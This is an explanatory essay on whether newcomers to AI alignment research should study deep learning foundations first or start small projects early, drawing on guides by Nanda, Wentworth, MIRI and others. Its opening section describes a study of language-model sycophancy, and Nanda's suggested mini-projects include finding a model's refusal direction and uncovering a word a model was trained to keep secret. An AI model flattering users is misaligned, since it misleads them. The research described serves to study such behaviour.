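# Learning deep learning foundations first or starting alignment research early

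## What a newcomer has to decide

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to check whether they do. Many people who want to enter the field come from other fields and get conflicting advice about how to begin. Some advisers tell them to master the mathematics and workings of neural networks first, through textbooks and courses. Others tell them to learn the minimum and pick up the rest while running small research projects.

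A programmer who writes Python at work, remembers calculus from school and has never trained a neural network might have ten free hours a week, or about 500 a year. They could spend those hours studying a linear algebra textbook or running a clumsy first experiment, and experienced researchers disagree about which is better.

### What alignment researchers do

Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a common one, under which an AI is aligned if its goals, values and behaviours match what its creators or operators intend. Scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice much of the research has the narrower aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

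The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours places most of this work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical alignment research. Empirical researchers run experiments on actual models, while theoretical researchers work with proofs and concepts, often about systems that do not exist yet.

A recent empirical example concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. Developers train such a model in stages: pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text; supervised fine-tuning, on selected prompts with good responses; and preference training, on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Earlier papers mostly blamed preference training for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running three sycophancy benchmarks on three open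 models, using the copies their developers had released after every stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

They then used 450 prompts, each with one answer that agreed with the user and one that did not, to extract a direction in the model's internal activity associated with sycophancy. They checked that shifting the activity along this direction changed the model's behavior, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. This second half of the study is mechanistic interpretability, which examines how a model's internal computations produce its behavior.

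Theoretical work calls for different preparation. In AI debate, two powerful AIs argue over a hard question and so break it down into simpler claims that a person can judge directly. Li, Xun and Chen (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed new rules for such a debate and proved that being honest and correct is a dominant strategy under them, meaning each debater's best choice whatever the other does. They also proved that no other rules can do better on the same class of problems while treating the human judge as a black box that can only be queried. Following the proof requires complexity theory and game theory, but no experience of training a network.

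The programmer's background points toward empirical research, which according to 80,000 Hours involves a lot of programming and has more jobs. The argument about preparation is also mostly about empirical work, but it applies to theorists too. In *AGI safety career advice*, the researcher Richard Ngo (2023) advises even theoretically minded people to plan on working with models regularly.

### The foundations and how they depend on each other

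A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The deep learning foundations are the mathematics, programming and knowledge of networks that experiments on models presuppose. Neel Nanda and Jess Smith, in a guide for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, give a list close to this one:

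- Linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, describes what a layer of a network does: it takes in a list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix.
- Probability is the form of a language model's output, which gives every possible next token a probability. It also helps an experimenter judge whether a difference between two scores could be chance.
- The chain rule and backpropagation tell the training program which way to move each parameter.
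- The transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and anyone who wants to read or alter a model's internal activity has to know its parts.
- PyTorch is a Python library for building and training networks.
- Training and evaluation cover the choice of data, loss and settings, and the measurement of the result on examples that the model did not see in training.

Some of these rest on others. One line of dependence runs like this:

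derivative → chain rule → backpropagation → gradient descent → fine-tuning

A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes with another, and the programmer knows it from school. The chain rule handles quantities that depend on each other in sequence. If $y$ depends on $u$, and $u$ depends on $x$, then

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{dy}{du}\,\frac{du}{dx}.$$

A toy network might multiply its input by a parameter $a$, then the result by a parameter $b$. With input 2, $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$, it outputs 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. The rate at which the loss changes with $a$ is the product of the rates along the path. The loss changes at a rate of $2 \times (3 - 5) = -4$ with the output, the output at a rate of 0.5 with the intermediate result, and the intermediate result at a rate of 2 with $a$. The product is −4, which is negative, so raising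 $a$ lowers the loss. With $a = 3.4$, the output is 3.4 and the loss falls to 2.56.

Nanda and Smith describe backpropagation as just the chain rule on functions of many variables. It works backward from the loss, so it computes a shared factor (the first −4 above, also a factor in the gradient for $b$) only once. Gradient descent repeats small downhill steps, like the one from 3 to 3.4, for all parameters together. Fine-tuning is gradient descent that starts from an already trained model and uses a smaller, chosen dataset.

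Backpropagation adds linear algebra to the prerequisites. With many variables, the derivatives form a matrix, and computing the gradient (the loss's derivatives with respect to the parameters) means multiplying a vector by that matrix. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives this as one of the key reasons deep learning needs linear algebra.

Each item in the chain is a prerequisite for explaining why the next one works, but not for using it. PyTorch computes derivatives automatically, so someone who has forgotten how to differentiate $x^2$ can still fine-tune a model with a short script. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) states that readers do not need its material before they start training networks; it is written for people who know the basics and want to understand the underlying mathematics. *Preliminaries*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep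 Learning*, includes automatic derivatives among its "survival skills" and remarks that "you can forget much of the calculus you just learned."

Different parts of a single paper can also require different foundations. Running the benchmarks in the sycophancy study requires Python and some care with statistics, but no calculus. Extracting the sycophancy direction requires understanding vectors and projections, and knowing fairly exactly where in a transformer to measure. Nanda and Smith make the same distinction more generally. They write that mechanistic interpretability researchers can't treat the transformer as a black box, which is often possible in ordinary machine learning.

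### Two policies and the mixtures between them

Foundations-first means mastering these subjects through textbooks and courses before attempting research. Its main appeal is that a person learns each idea in context, alongside related ideas. Early start means learning a small minimum and then learning mainly through projects. It relies on just-in-time learning, in which a person picks up a prerequisite only when they find that a project requires it.

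Few advisers recommend either policy without qualification. The independent researcher John Wentworth comes closest to foundations-first. In *Study Guide* (2021), he recommends "studying a lot" and lists subjects ranging from linear algebra to microeconomics, control theory and statistical mechanics. But he also thinks that skipping prerequisites is often a good idea, tells readers they need not study everything on the list, and says he learned most of the topics because he needed them for a problem that interested him.

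In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda tells newcomers to learn "the absolute minimal basics as quickly as possible" and to move on after a month at most. He then recommends mini-projects, which are throwaway research exercises of one to five days done to learn. He would have beginners first practice the skills where they can find out soonest whether they did something right. He leaves research taste, the judgment of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, for later because that feedback takes a long time to arrive.

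Nanda's one-month minimum assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning, and it includes coding a simple transformer from scratch. A footnote puts the month at about 200 working hours. For the programmer with ten hours a week, that is 20 weeks of preparation, even under the policy meant to be quick. A five-day mini-project after that would take about another month.

Organised programmes combine foundations with research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches machine learning for AI safety. For its ninth run, in October and November 2026, it looked for applicants who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and planned to send them about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. An optional first week covers the fundamentals, including backpropagation. The next three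 weeks are mostly structured exercises on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and model evaluation. The last week is a small research project, often a replication (redoing a published experiment to see whether the result holds). People who cannot leave a job for a month can work through the course materials alone. MATS, a fellowship of several months that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, focuses more on research projects.

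Each of these arrangements is a bet on how much a month of project work teaches someone with a given level of knowledge, compared with a month of study. Someone who knows almost nothing must learn more from study, since a person who cannot yet load a model learns little from trying, and even Nanda sets a minimum to learn first. As a person learns more, further study of a given topic teaches less and less, as Wentworth himself says, and at some point projects begin to teach more than study. Advocates of an early start think this happens within weeks of full-time work, while advocates of learning foundations first think it happens much later. The point may also differ between kinds of knowledge. Ngo thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin deep learning research and that coding skill matters much more, which would put programmers ahead of many mathematicians.

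### The dispute in its participants' words

In a post titled *Build knowledge base first or backchain* on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, someone asked what ratio of "pre-learning to filling-in-gaps" leads to deeper and quicker insights. Backchaining means starting from a goal and working backward to what it requires. The questioner was afraid of going too deep into something that turns out to be trivial, and also of pursuing an approach that a better-read person would have immediately seen was wrong.

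CharlesRW, one of three people who answered, admitted a heavy bias toward study but granted that starting from a problem saves time and gives direct experience of research. CharlesRW worried that someone who learns a concept through only one problem may base their understanding on an atypical example, and then have trouble using the concept elsewhere. CharlesRW suggested studying subjects such as linear algebra and probability in their own right, and learning only what each of the other theories is about, so as to know where to look later.

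After about a year of this kind of preparation, Thomas Kwa proposed learning the obviously necessary mathematics and picking up everything else "lazily, as it comes up". The aim was to get feedback by repeatedly posing and solving small problems. Kwa thought that a programme like Wentworth's requires too much background study before any contact with the problem. People in a mature field know which mathematics has proved useful, but alignment has no settled framework to guide that choice. Kwa therefore found it "a bit perverse" to study every field that might help before looking at the subproblems others have already isolated.

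Roman Leventov rejected the question as too vague. In his view, someone who wants a job at a large AI company should learn whatever the hiring manager values, someone founding a company on a specific alignment idea needs more depth first, and someone going into AI governance should mostly backchain, or work backward from their goal to what they need to learn.

CharlesRW and Kwa agree more than their general attitudes suggest. Both would have the programmer learn linear algebra and probability first, and both would leave a lot for later. They disagree about what else belongs in the foundations and how harmful it is to learn a concept in the middle of a project.

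### Why advice resembles the adviser

Wentworth observes that alignment researchers have "wildly different recommendations on paths into the field", which usually correlate with the paths they took themselves. He says his guide "largely reflects my own path", which included a lot of coursework. For linear algebra alone, he read three textbooks and took two courses, then took two more in linear systems. Nanda is skeptical of doctorates for many people, but calls himself somewhat biased because he has no PhD and thinks his career would have gone far worse had he tried to get one.

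The correlation may be harmless. Wentworth notes that recommendations also vary with the kind of work a researcher does, and a theorist who draws on economics and statistical mechanics may need to read more than someone who runs benchmarks. Each adviser could then be right about their own area. The more worrying possibility is that people recommend what worked for them without having seen the alternative. Nobody takes both routes from the same starting point, and those who followed a route and got nowhere seldom write guides to it. Nanda can draw on more than his own career because he has supervised a number of MATS fellows, but they were selected competitively and may not be typical of newcomers.

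A successful researcher's advice is decent evidence that a route can work, but weak evidence that it works better than another route for someone else. Wentworth concedes this in a companion piece, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), writing that "we don't currently know what the right combination of background knowledge is." He won his first grant about a year after leaving a data science job. He guesses that someone with the same background who knew the goal from the start would need a few months, but adds that this background was already well above zero.

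It is also easy to overlook how much the person giving advice already knew. Kwa's obvious prerequisites were linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms, and Kwa mostly had them already. For a programmer with only school calculus, learning them could take two or three university courses.

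## Studying the foundations first

Someone who studies before doing research has to choose which subjects to learn, in what order, and when to stop. Since about 2015, several researchers have published study plans for newcomers that cover these choices. The plans differ considerably on what counts as a foundation, mostly because they were meant for different kinds of research. Nearly all were published before 2025, and the publisher of the oldest has twice told readers to start elsewhere.

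### MIRI's research guide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, spent many years on theoretical alignment research. Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, written mostly in 2015, describes a route in which newcomers learn the basics, choose one research topic to study in depth, and then try to solve an open problem in that topic.

The basics start with set theory, because mathematicians express most modern mathematics in its terms, and go on to computability, logic, probability, statistics and machine learning. The research topics are much narrower. One of them, logical uncertainty, concerns a gap in probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Soares imagines a box containing a complicated machine that carries a ball to one of two exits. A reasoner could know exactly how the machine works and still not have time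 to deduce where the ball will come out. When Soares wrote the guide, no formal theory covered this kind of reasoning. For newcomers who wanted to work on such a theory, he listed papers and suggested reading some extra chapters on probability first.

Soares could keep the list fairly short because he knew what it was for. When he first published it, he explained that he had included only what people directly needed in order to understand MIRI's current research. One reader protested that it had no textbook on practical AI. Soares answered that such knowledge was an asset but not a prerequisite, since MIRI was still trying to work out what a safe system would be in principle. (Later versions do include one.)

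He also asked readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away," but to skip what they know, drop topics that don't interest them, and move back and forth between the basics and the research.

A reading list tied this closely to one research programme goes out of date as the programme changes. MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016. The guide had changed little since 2015 when, in March 2019, MIRI added a note at the top inviting programmers to apply for engineering jobs that didn't require familiarity with its research. In the same note, MIRI quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who had found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. In a second note, from June 2022, MIRI said it was hiring less and sent newcomers to other material, including John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*.

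Both notes also recommend MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which rejects the idea of research as "study, then contribute." According to the guide, people who think this way end up collecting information for its own sake, because there is always more to read and it is hard to predict how much is enough. It suggests that newcomers write down what confuses them, choose the most interesting question, try to turn it into a claim that is definitely true or false, and go back to papers and proofs when the question requires it. Much of MIRI's own progress, it says, happens roughly this way. However, MIRI's researchers already knew the mathematics, unlike the people Soares wrote his guide for.

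### Wentworth's guide

Wentworth did not tie his *Study Guide* to any one agenda. He organised it around four principles:

- **Breadth over depth.** A first or second exposure to a subject supplies most of its questions and tools, and after that a person knows what to look up.
- **Generalising.** Readers should practise applying a concept to problems very unlike the ones it came with.
- **Being able to model anything.** If there is some kind of system that a person could not describe mathematically even in principle, they should study whatever field can.
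- **High volume.** Wentworth traces his own main ideas about alignment to a great many places.

He gives the reasoning in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021). A bridge builder should learn and practise the known methods because engineers basically understand bridges, but nobody has that kind of understanding of how to cure cancer or build a fusion power plant. If the specialists' methods were sufficient, they would have solved these problems already, so whatever is missing probably has to come from another field.

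Wentworth illustrates this with the card game Proset. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player has to find a group of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. A card with red and blue, one with blue and green, and one with red and green would do, since each colour appears twice. Now write each card as a column, with a 1 for every colour it has and a 0 for every colour it lacks:

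$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The player is looking for columns that add up to even numbers. Row reduction, a routine method from linear algebra, finds them quickly even with many cards.

Most people who have taken linear algebra can carry out row reduction. Noticing that a game is a linear algebra problem is harder, and courses give little practice at it. Wentworth therefore advises keeping 10 to 20 unsolved problems in mind and trying each new tool on them. His own list included genetically engineering a dragon and beating the financial markets, which he tried to do with linear algebra when he first studied it.

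Wentworth's students would apply what they learn from the beginning, though mostly to problems they are unlikely to solve. He would skip prerequisites such as real analysis, abstract algebra and topology, which are central to many mathematics degrees, because later courses review the useful parts. One commenter on the guide objected that even people with purely practical interests need these subjects if they plan to do any higher mathematics.

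Wentworth spent five or six years learning most of the material, starting from high school. He doubted that better planning could save more than a year or two, though he thought some people could plausibly go twice as fast outside college. If four years of college amount to about 6,000 hours of study, a programmer with ten free hours a week would need 12 years. Another commenter complained that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time, and thought guidance from an established mentor was worth more than any list. Wentworth replied that the benefits of the subjects add up, so each is useful without the rest. A reader who returned to the guide four years later had studied much the same things and enjoyed having the toolkit, but did not yet know whether it would do any good.

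### Plans for people who want to run experiments

Wentworth and Soares were both writing mainly for theorists. In 2022, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton published a deep learning curriculum for empirical work. Its nine topics include transformers, scaling laws (how performance changes with model size and data), reinforcement learning and interpretability, and it consists mostly of papers and exercises. Hilton intended it for newcomers to deep learning who already know the basics, and expected most of them to find it pretty challenging, especially without a mentor. He added advice on prerequisites and some easier alternatives.

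One person who worked through the course alone, with some earlier experience of deep learning, logged about 134 hours. They skipped two topics and only half finished a third. Interpretability took 8 hours and reinforcement learning took 36. There were no official solutions, so they often could not tell whether an answer was right. When they trained a language model on human feedback and it did no better than the original, they blamed the small size of the model and dataset but had no way to check. A great advantage of a course over a research project is that students quickly find out whether they have made a mistake, and a self-taught student can lose much of that advantage.

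This learner got more help from the London bootcamp ARENA's exercises, which come with fuller instructions. ARENA put its materials online because it had far more applicants than places, and it was still running bootcamps in late 2026. Hilton's curriculum may have been maintained less actively. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, it had not changed for about five months as of May 2024. Someone choosing between the two today would do better to start with ARENA.

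Another plan, from about 2022, sets out seven levels of skill for a research engineer in AI safety, in the format of a role-playing game. Its author was not yet a research engineer and compiled it from other guides and from conversations with people in the field. The levels are the arguments about AI risk, software engineering, machine learning with its mathematics, deep learning, transformers, reimplementing published papers, and original experiments. The author estimates that each takes at least 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 in total, which is about 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week.

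A working programmer could skip most of the software engineering but would still spend 500 to 1,000 hours, or one to two years, before reaching original experiments. The author expects people to spend about half their time building things and suggests going light on the mathematics.

The hours are rough guesses. A commenter questioned whether someone at the sixth level could reimplement a paper in 10 to 20 hours, citing one person who had needed 220 and a DeepMind job notice that allowed a few hundred. The author conceded that the figure was mostly made up. At 200 hours each, the five papers in that level alone would take 1,000 hours.

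### What Alex Turner remembered

In 2018 Alex Turner, then a graduate student, set out to work through MIRI's guide. He reviewed the books as he finished them in *Becoming Stronger*, under the name TurnTrout. They included two volumes of analysis and books on set theory, AI, linear algebra, statistics, reinforcement learning, computability and topology. He read about one textbook a month in the first few months.

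Turner later concluded that he had learned to write proofs and read equations fluently, but he estimated that he had not retained 95% of the material. Four months after reading a third of a graph theory textbook, he barely recalled what had been new to him in it. In early 2020 he failed an interview because he could not compute an integral that needed only high-school calculus, although he had revised calculus the previous spring. He did stay fluent in real analysis, which he used regularly in his research.

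Studying foundations first depends on people remembering the material until a project requires it. If Turner's experience is typical, they will have to relearn much of it, and a month of early study is worth less than it seems at the time. He is only one person, though, and he was recovering from a wrist injury and depression for part of this period.

To fix this, he began using Anki, a flashcard program that shows each card again at increasing intervals. His cards included small problems as well as definitions. After ten weeks he had about 900 cards and was spending around half an hour a day on them. He enjoyed textbooks again because he was retaining what he read. Half an hour a day would take up more than a third of the programmer's ten hours a week, although reviews take less time once a person stops adding cards.

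Turner still believes in learning things in order. Someone who takes up quantum mechanics without knowing linear algebra has to learn the algebra, the physical postulates and their connection to the real world all at once, which he thinks takes longer than learning them one by one. But he no longer finishes every textbook. He learns the most useful fifth and moves on, confident that crucial concepts come up often enough for anyone who missed one to notice.

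### Skycak's argument about invisible gaps

Justin Skycak, in *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, is much less confident that people notice what they are missing. He builds courses at Math Academy, an online mathematics school, where he and his colleagues work out by hand which topics depend on which (*How Math Academy Creates its Knowledge Graph*). His job gives him a commercial interest in the answer, but also a lot of experience with where students get stuck.

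He imagines someone who wants to compute a network's gradients by backpropagation but does not know calculus. They ask what the squiggly "d" in the formula means, then why the derivatives have to be multiplied together and how to differentiate an activation function, the nonlinear function that a layer applies to its results. They keep asking questions until they reach mathematics they already know.

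At this point they have learned no calculus. They have only a list of topics, roughly a calculus syllabus, which they wrote without having taken the course. As they work back up the list, they get stuck wherever a topic is missing, and they cannot tell which one it is. Skycak expects most people to give up eventually. He thinks the few who persist will take longer than they would in a well-ordered course and will probably still have more gaps in their knowledge.

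The toy network with input 2, $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$ shows how such an omission could happen. In that network, $a$ affects the loss along a single path, so a learner who worked backward from that example would list the ordinary chain rule and think the list was complete.

But transformers contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the toy network's second step does this too, its output is $0.5 \times 6 + 6 = 9$. With a right answer of 5 the loss is 16, and it changes at a rate of $2 \times (9 - 5) = 8$ with the output. Now $a$ affects the loss along two paths, and their contributions have to be added:

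$$\frac{dL}{da} = 8 \times 0.5 \times 2 + 8 \times 1 \times 2 = 8 + 16 = 24.$$

Someone who knows only the single-path rule might follow the path through $b$ and get 8. This has the right sign, so a small gradient descent step would still lower the loss, and they might not suspect a mistake.

In *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, CharlesRW worries about people learning a concept from one odd example, which is another argument for a course. CharlesRW also thinks people learn better when they study a subject for its own sake, because they feel less pressure to get it over with, and that studying it in order gives them a sense of how a field progresses. But courses have the opposite weakness, because they show only standard examples. To counter this, CharlesRW suggests playing around with the material and keeping an important problem in mind, which is close to what Wentworth recommends.

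Turner may be right that people usually notice when they lack something important, but they can notice that they are stuck without knowing what to study. Skycak's argument is strongest on this point. It is weaker as an argument against starting early, because he compares a good course with a learner who has to reconstruct calculus from their own questions, while someone working on a project can open the same calculus textbook at the right chapter. PyTorch would also compute the 24 correctly without help. The gap matters most to people who need to derive a gradient themselves or explain why training went wrong.

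Skycak's own evidence comes from several years of teaching machine learning to high-school students, one of whom won a $250,000 science prize. He does not compare them with similar students who learned another way. Experiments on mastery learning, in which students have to master each unit before starting the next, are a better test of his claim.

Skycak thinks projects are great for pulling knowledge together once a student has some. He also thinks students should choose their subjects by working backward from the goal. For machine learning, that means calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics, but not abstract algebra or number theory. In *Critique of Article*, he adds that foundational study comes to an end. Students should learn explicit skills as far as the available courses go, then learn from a large volume of practice. Courses go very far in calculus, but in alignment they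 don't go far beyond transformers and the standard experiments, so even on Skycak's view a student would have to switch to practice fairly soon.

A software engineer who had dropped out of high school wrote to Skycak that they had started with a practical machine learning course but could not get past simple problems. They then went back to school algebra and worked up through calculus, linear algebra and probability. They concluded that people need both approaches, in an order that depends on what they are worst at.

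### Theoretical work, where nobody knows the right mathematics

Skycak can list the mathematics that machine learning requires because many people have already used it, but nobody can write such a list for the theory of aligning systems that do not exist yet. Thomas Kwa and Wentworth draw opposite conclusions from the lack of such a list.

Kwa advises theorists to look at the subproblems others have isolated before studying widely. For example, someone who wants to build a reliably conservative agent, meaning one that avoids drastic actions, first has to decide whether they want that property, then find a precise definition, and perhaps discard it when the definition fails. Kwa calls this work philosophy. Textbooks on economics or dynamical systems might suggest ideas, but they give no practice at this work, and theorems that result from such reading are likely to be useless. Kwa would rather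 theorists learned how to do research, for example by completing half a PhD or working with someone experienced.

Wentworth concludes that researchers should have as many tools as possible, since nobody can predict which will matter. His own work on agency draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warns newcomers who know only programming and some machine learning that other people have probably already had their ideas. He has since argued that people usually find a way into the hard parts of alignment by noticing an analogy with something they already know, so he would like to recruit physicists, who know a lot of applied mathematics. He thinks people could learn most of this mathematics by themselves if they stayed motivated, but that many do not.

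Wentworth also has reason to distrust the subproblems Kwa would start from. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he says his hope that the field would settle on shared methods and speed up is "basically dead." He opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. If alignment researchers are also searching where it is easiest to look, newcomers who choose their reading based on the existing subproblems will learn the mathematics of the wrong problems.

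Broad study could help theorists if they mostly lack ideas from other fields, even when most of it goes unused, but another textbook will not help much if what they lack is practice at making vague questions precise. There is little evidence either way. Wentworth can say where his ideas came from, but he cannot know which ideas he would have had after reading less. The history of MIRI's guide suggests that narrow preparation is risky. Someone who spent the years after 2015 mastering its reading list would have finished around the time MIRI began recommending other things. Kwa could take that as a reason to study less in advance, and Wentworth as a reason to study broader subjects.

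In the more recent *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT goes further than Kwa and suggests reading some of the less mathematical work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and not much else. TsviBT, who spent about a decade on the problem, believes nobody has yet stated the important questions properly and tells newcomers, "You cannot read the understanding that you need." TsviBT suggests they instead invent complete proposals for a safe and useful AI, work out why each one fails, and do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. TsviBT acknowledges giving no evidence for this advice.

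Wentworth recommends a similar exercise, the Alignment Game Tree, in which people propose alignment strategies, look for ways they would fail and try to repair them. When a commenter on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* asked him how to choose what to study, he suggested doing the exercise relatively early and then studying whatever seems useful. He added that anyone who ends up studying only machine learning has probably not taken the exercise very far.

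Another researcher commented there that studying a topic to do something with it was much easier than studying it for its own sake. When they were new to alignment and had no research to prepare for, they gave themselves a reason to study by writing an introductory talk about the field.

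## Learning the minimum and then doing small projects

Someone who learns through projects always has a reason to study, because each gap in their knowledge holds up something they want to finish. But they may start out knowing too little to make progress or notice their mistakes. Neel Nanda's September 2025 guide is the fullest attempt to specify the minimum to learn and what to do next. He wrote it for mechanistic interpretability, where experiments need unusually few resources.

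### Nanda's three stages

For the first stage, which lasts a month at most, Nanda counts these as essential:

- fluency in linear algebra, which he considers by far the most valuable mathematics for the field
- enough PyTorch to write a simple transformer from scratch
- one software library for looking inside models
- four techniques, which learners should be able to apply to a small model

In activation patching, a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits this activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Learners need to use one but not train one. The fourth technique is to search a body of text for the passages that most strongly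 activate some part of the model.

Nanda also recommends learning a little probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, and tells people not to bother with other mathematics unless they enjoy it. He says they can look up code as much as they like, as long as they can explain each technique correctly. He advises them to skim most papers and read at least one closely. He often sees academics spend months reading papers before they write any code, and considers this a mistake. In an earlier guide, he told learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code, and set them small tests, such as training a network to recognise handwritten digits.

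The second stage is two to four weeks of mini-projects. One suggestion is to repeat an experiment that found a single direction in a model's activity that controls whether it refuses a request. Trying this on another model is fairly easy because the learner can reuse the original data, while looking for a direction for another concept means building a new dataset. Another is to take a model trained to keep a word secret and try as many methods as possible to find the word.

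Learners don't need a plan at this stage. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project trying to work out what is going on. But learners who have learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can change problems. They can also stop for half a day to learn some background, which Nanda describes as just-in-time learning, done a few hours at a time. After each mini-project, they spend at least an hour on a post-mortem, writing down what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently.

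In the third stage, projects become sprints of one to two weeks. After each one, the learner does another post-mortem and decides whether to continue. Nanda's default is to drop the project unless it looks truly promising, because beginners usually choose badly and then get attached to what they chose. A project that keeps looking promising eventually becomes a long one. Learners also begin to practise generating ideas, by writing down at least 20 in an hour or more. They start publishing their better results too, which he thinks are a newcomer's best credential.

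The first month's work takes 200 hours and the mini-projects add 100 to 200 more, so the programmer with ten hours a week would reach the first sprint after 30 to 40 weeks. Each sprint would then take five to ten weeks. This is slow, but the programmer would start experimenting much sooner than under the seven-level plan for research engineers.

A short list of basics also takes less time to replace when the field changes. By 2025 Nanda was calling several once-popular topics fads, including his own earlier work on tiny models trained on algorithmic tasks. Newcomers who had spent a month preparing for such a topic would have lost much less time than the people who spent years on MIRI's reading list.

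### Why the fastest feedback comes first

Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether one did them well.

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea without trying it |
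| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

Nanda suggests learning research skills roughly in order of how quickly they give feedback. In a 200-hour month, someone who gets a result every two hours has about 100 chances to correct themselves, while someone practising choosing research questions waits three months to see how each one turns out. He also thinks the fast skills are a good base for learning the slow ones. Until they can choose good questions themselves, newcomers can use one from a mentor or make a small extension to a published paper.

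The alignment researcher Ethan Perez has similar priorities for his collaborators. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to setting the direction of a project. With junior people he puts even more weight on execution, since he often sets the direction himself. He thinks most people can become good at these skills in 6 to 18 months, and says he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly six months into his own research. So learning even the skills with the fastest feedback takes much longer than Nanda's first two stages.

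A weakness of this ordering is that quick feedback may cover only part of what the learner did. A graph that appears after five minutes shows that the code runs, but the conclusion the learner draws from it may still be wrong. Nanda lists interpreting a result among the fast skills, but says that people are slow to learn to spot results that don't support their claims. To guard against wrong conclusions, he asks learners to spend five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be false before they test it. He also warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction before they can recognise a bad one.

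### The happiness exercise

In one of Nanda's exercises for the first stage, the learner builds a steering vector to make a language model sound happier. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the learner adds to the model's internal activity to change its behavior in a particular way.

They start by having a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. This takes some Python and one idea from experimental design, that the two groups should differ only in mood. If the happy prompts are about holidays and the sad ones about hospitals, the vector will partly stand for travel and medicine. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) avoids this by using six emotional versions of every scenario and subtracting the model's average activity across the six from its activity on each, which cancels most of what the versions share.

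Next, the learner runs a small model such as GPT-2 Small on every prompt and records its activity at the middle layer. They need to know the parts of a transformer for this, especially the residual stream. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token, 768 in GPT-2 Small, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. The residual connections that gave the toy network a second path work the same way. The learner has to leave out the first token because its numbers are often abnormally large.

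The learner also has to choose which of the other tokens to use. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) averages over all the tokens in a passage, while *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses only the last token before the model starts to answer. To see why one token could be enough, the learner can look up attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

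The vector itself is the average activity on the happy prompts minus the average on the sad ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h_i^{\text{happy}} - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h_i^{\text{sad}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the recorded activity for prompt $i$. Suppose the activity is just two numbers, averaging (3, 4) for the happy prompts and (1, 4) for the sad ones. Then $v$ is (2, 0). The second number cancels because its average is the same in both groups.

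At this point the learner needs to know how to subtract vectors and why averaging helps. Each prompt has quirks unrelated to mood. If the prompts are independent, averaging shrinks these quirks by the square root of the number of prompts, so they are about 5.7 times smaller in an average of 32 prompts than in a single prompt.

More careful versions require more mathematics. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also ran its models on 40 neutral stories, found the main directions in which the activity varied, and removed those directions from each emotion's vector. A learner who wants to copy this has to look up projections and principal component analysis, which are standard material in a second course on linear algebra or statistics. They can postpone this until the simple version works.

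To steer the model, the learner adds the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the added vector changes the residual stream. In PyTorch, adding the vector takes a hook, a short function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes. If the vector is (2, 0), the residual stream at some token is (0, 4), and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the result is (3, 4). The length grows from 4 to 5, so the change is large but the original activity is still there. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 would have almost no effect on the model. An $\alpha$ of 100 would give (200, 4), where the original activity is only a tiny part of the result, and the model would probably write nonsense.

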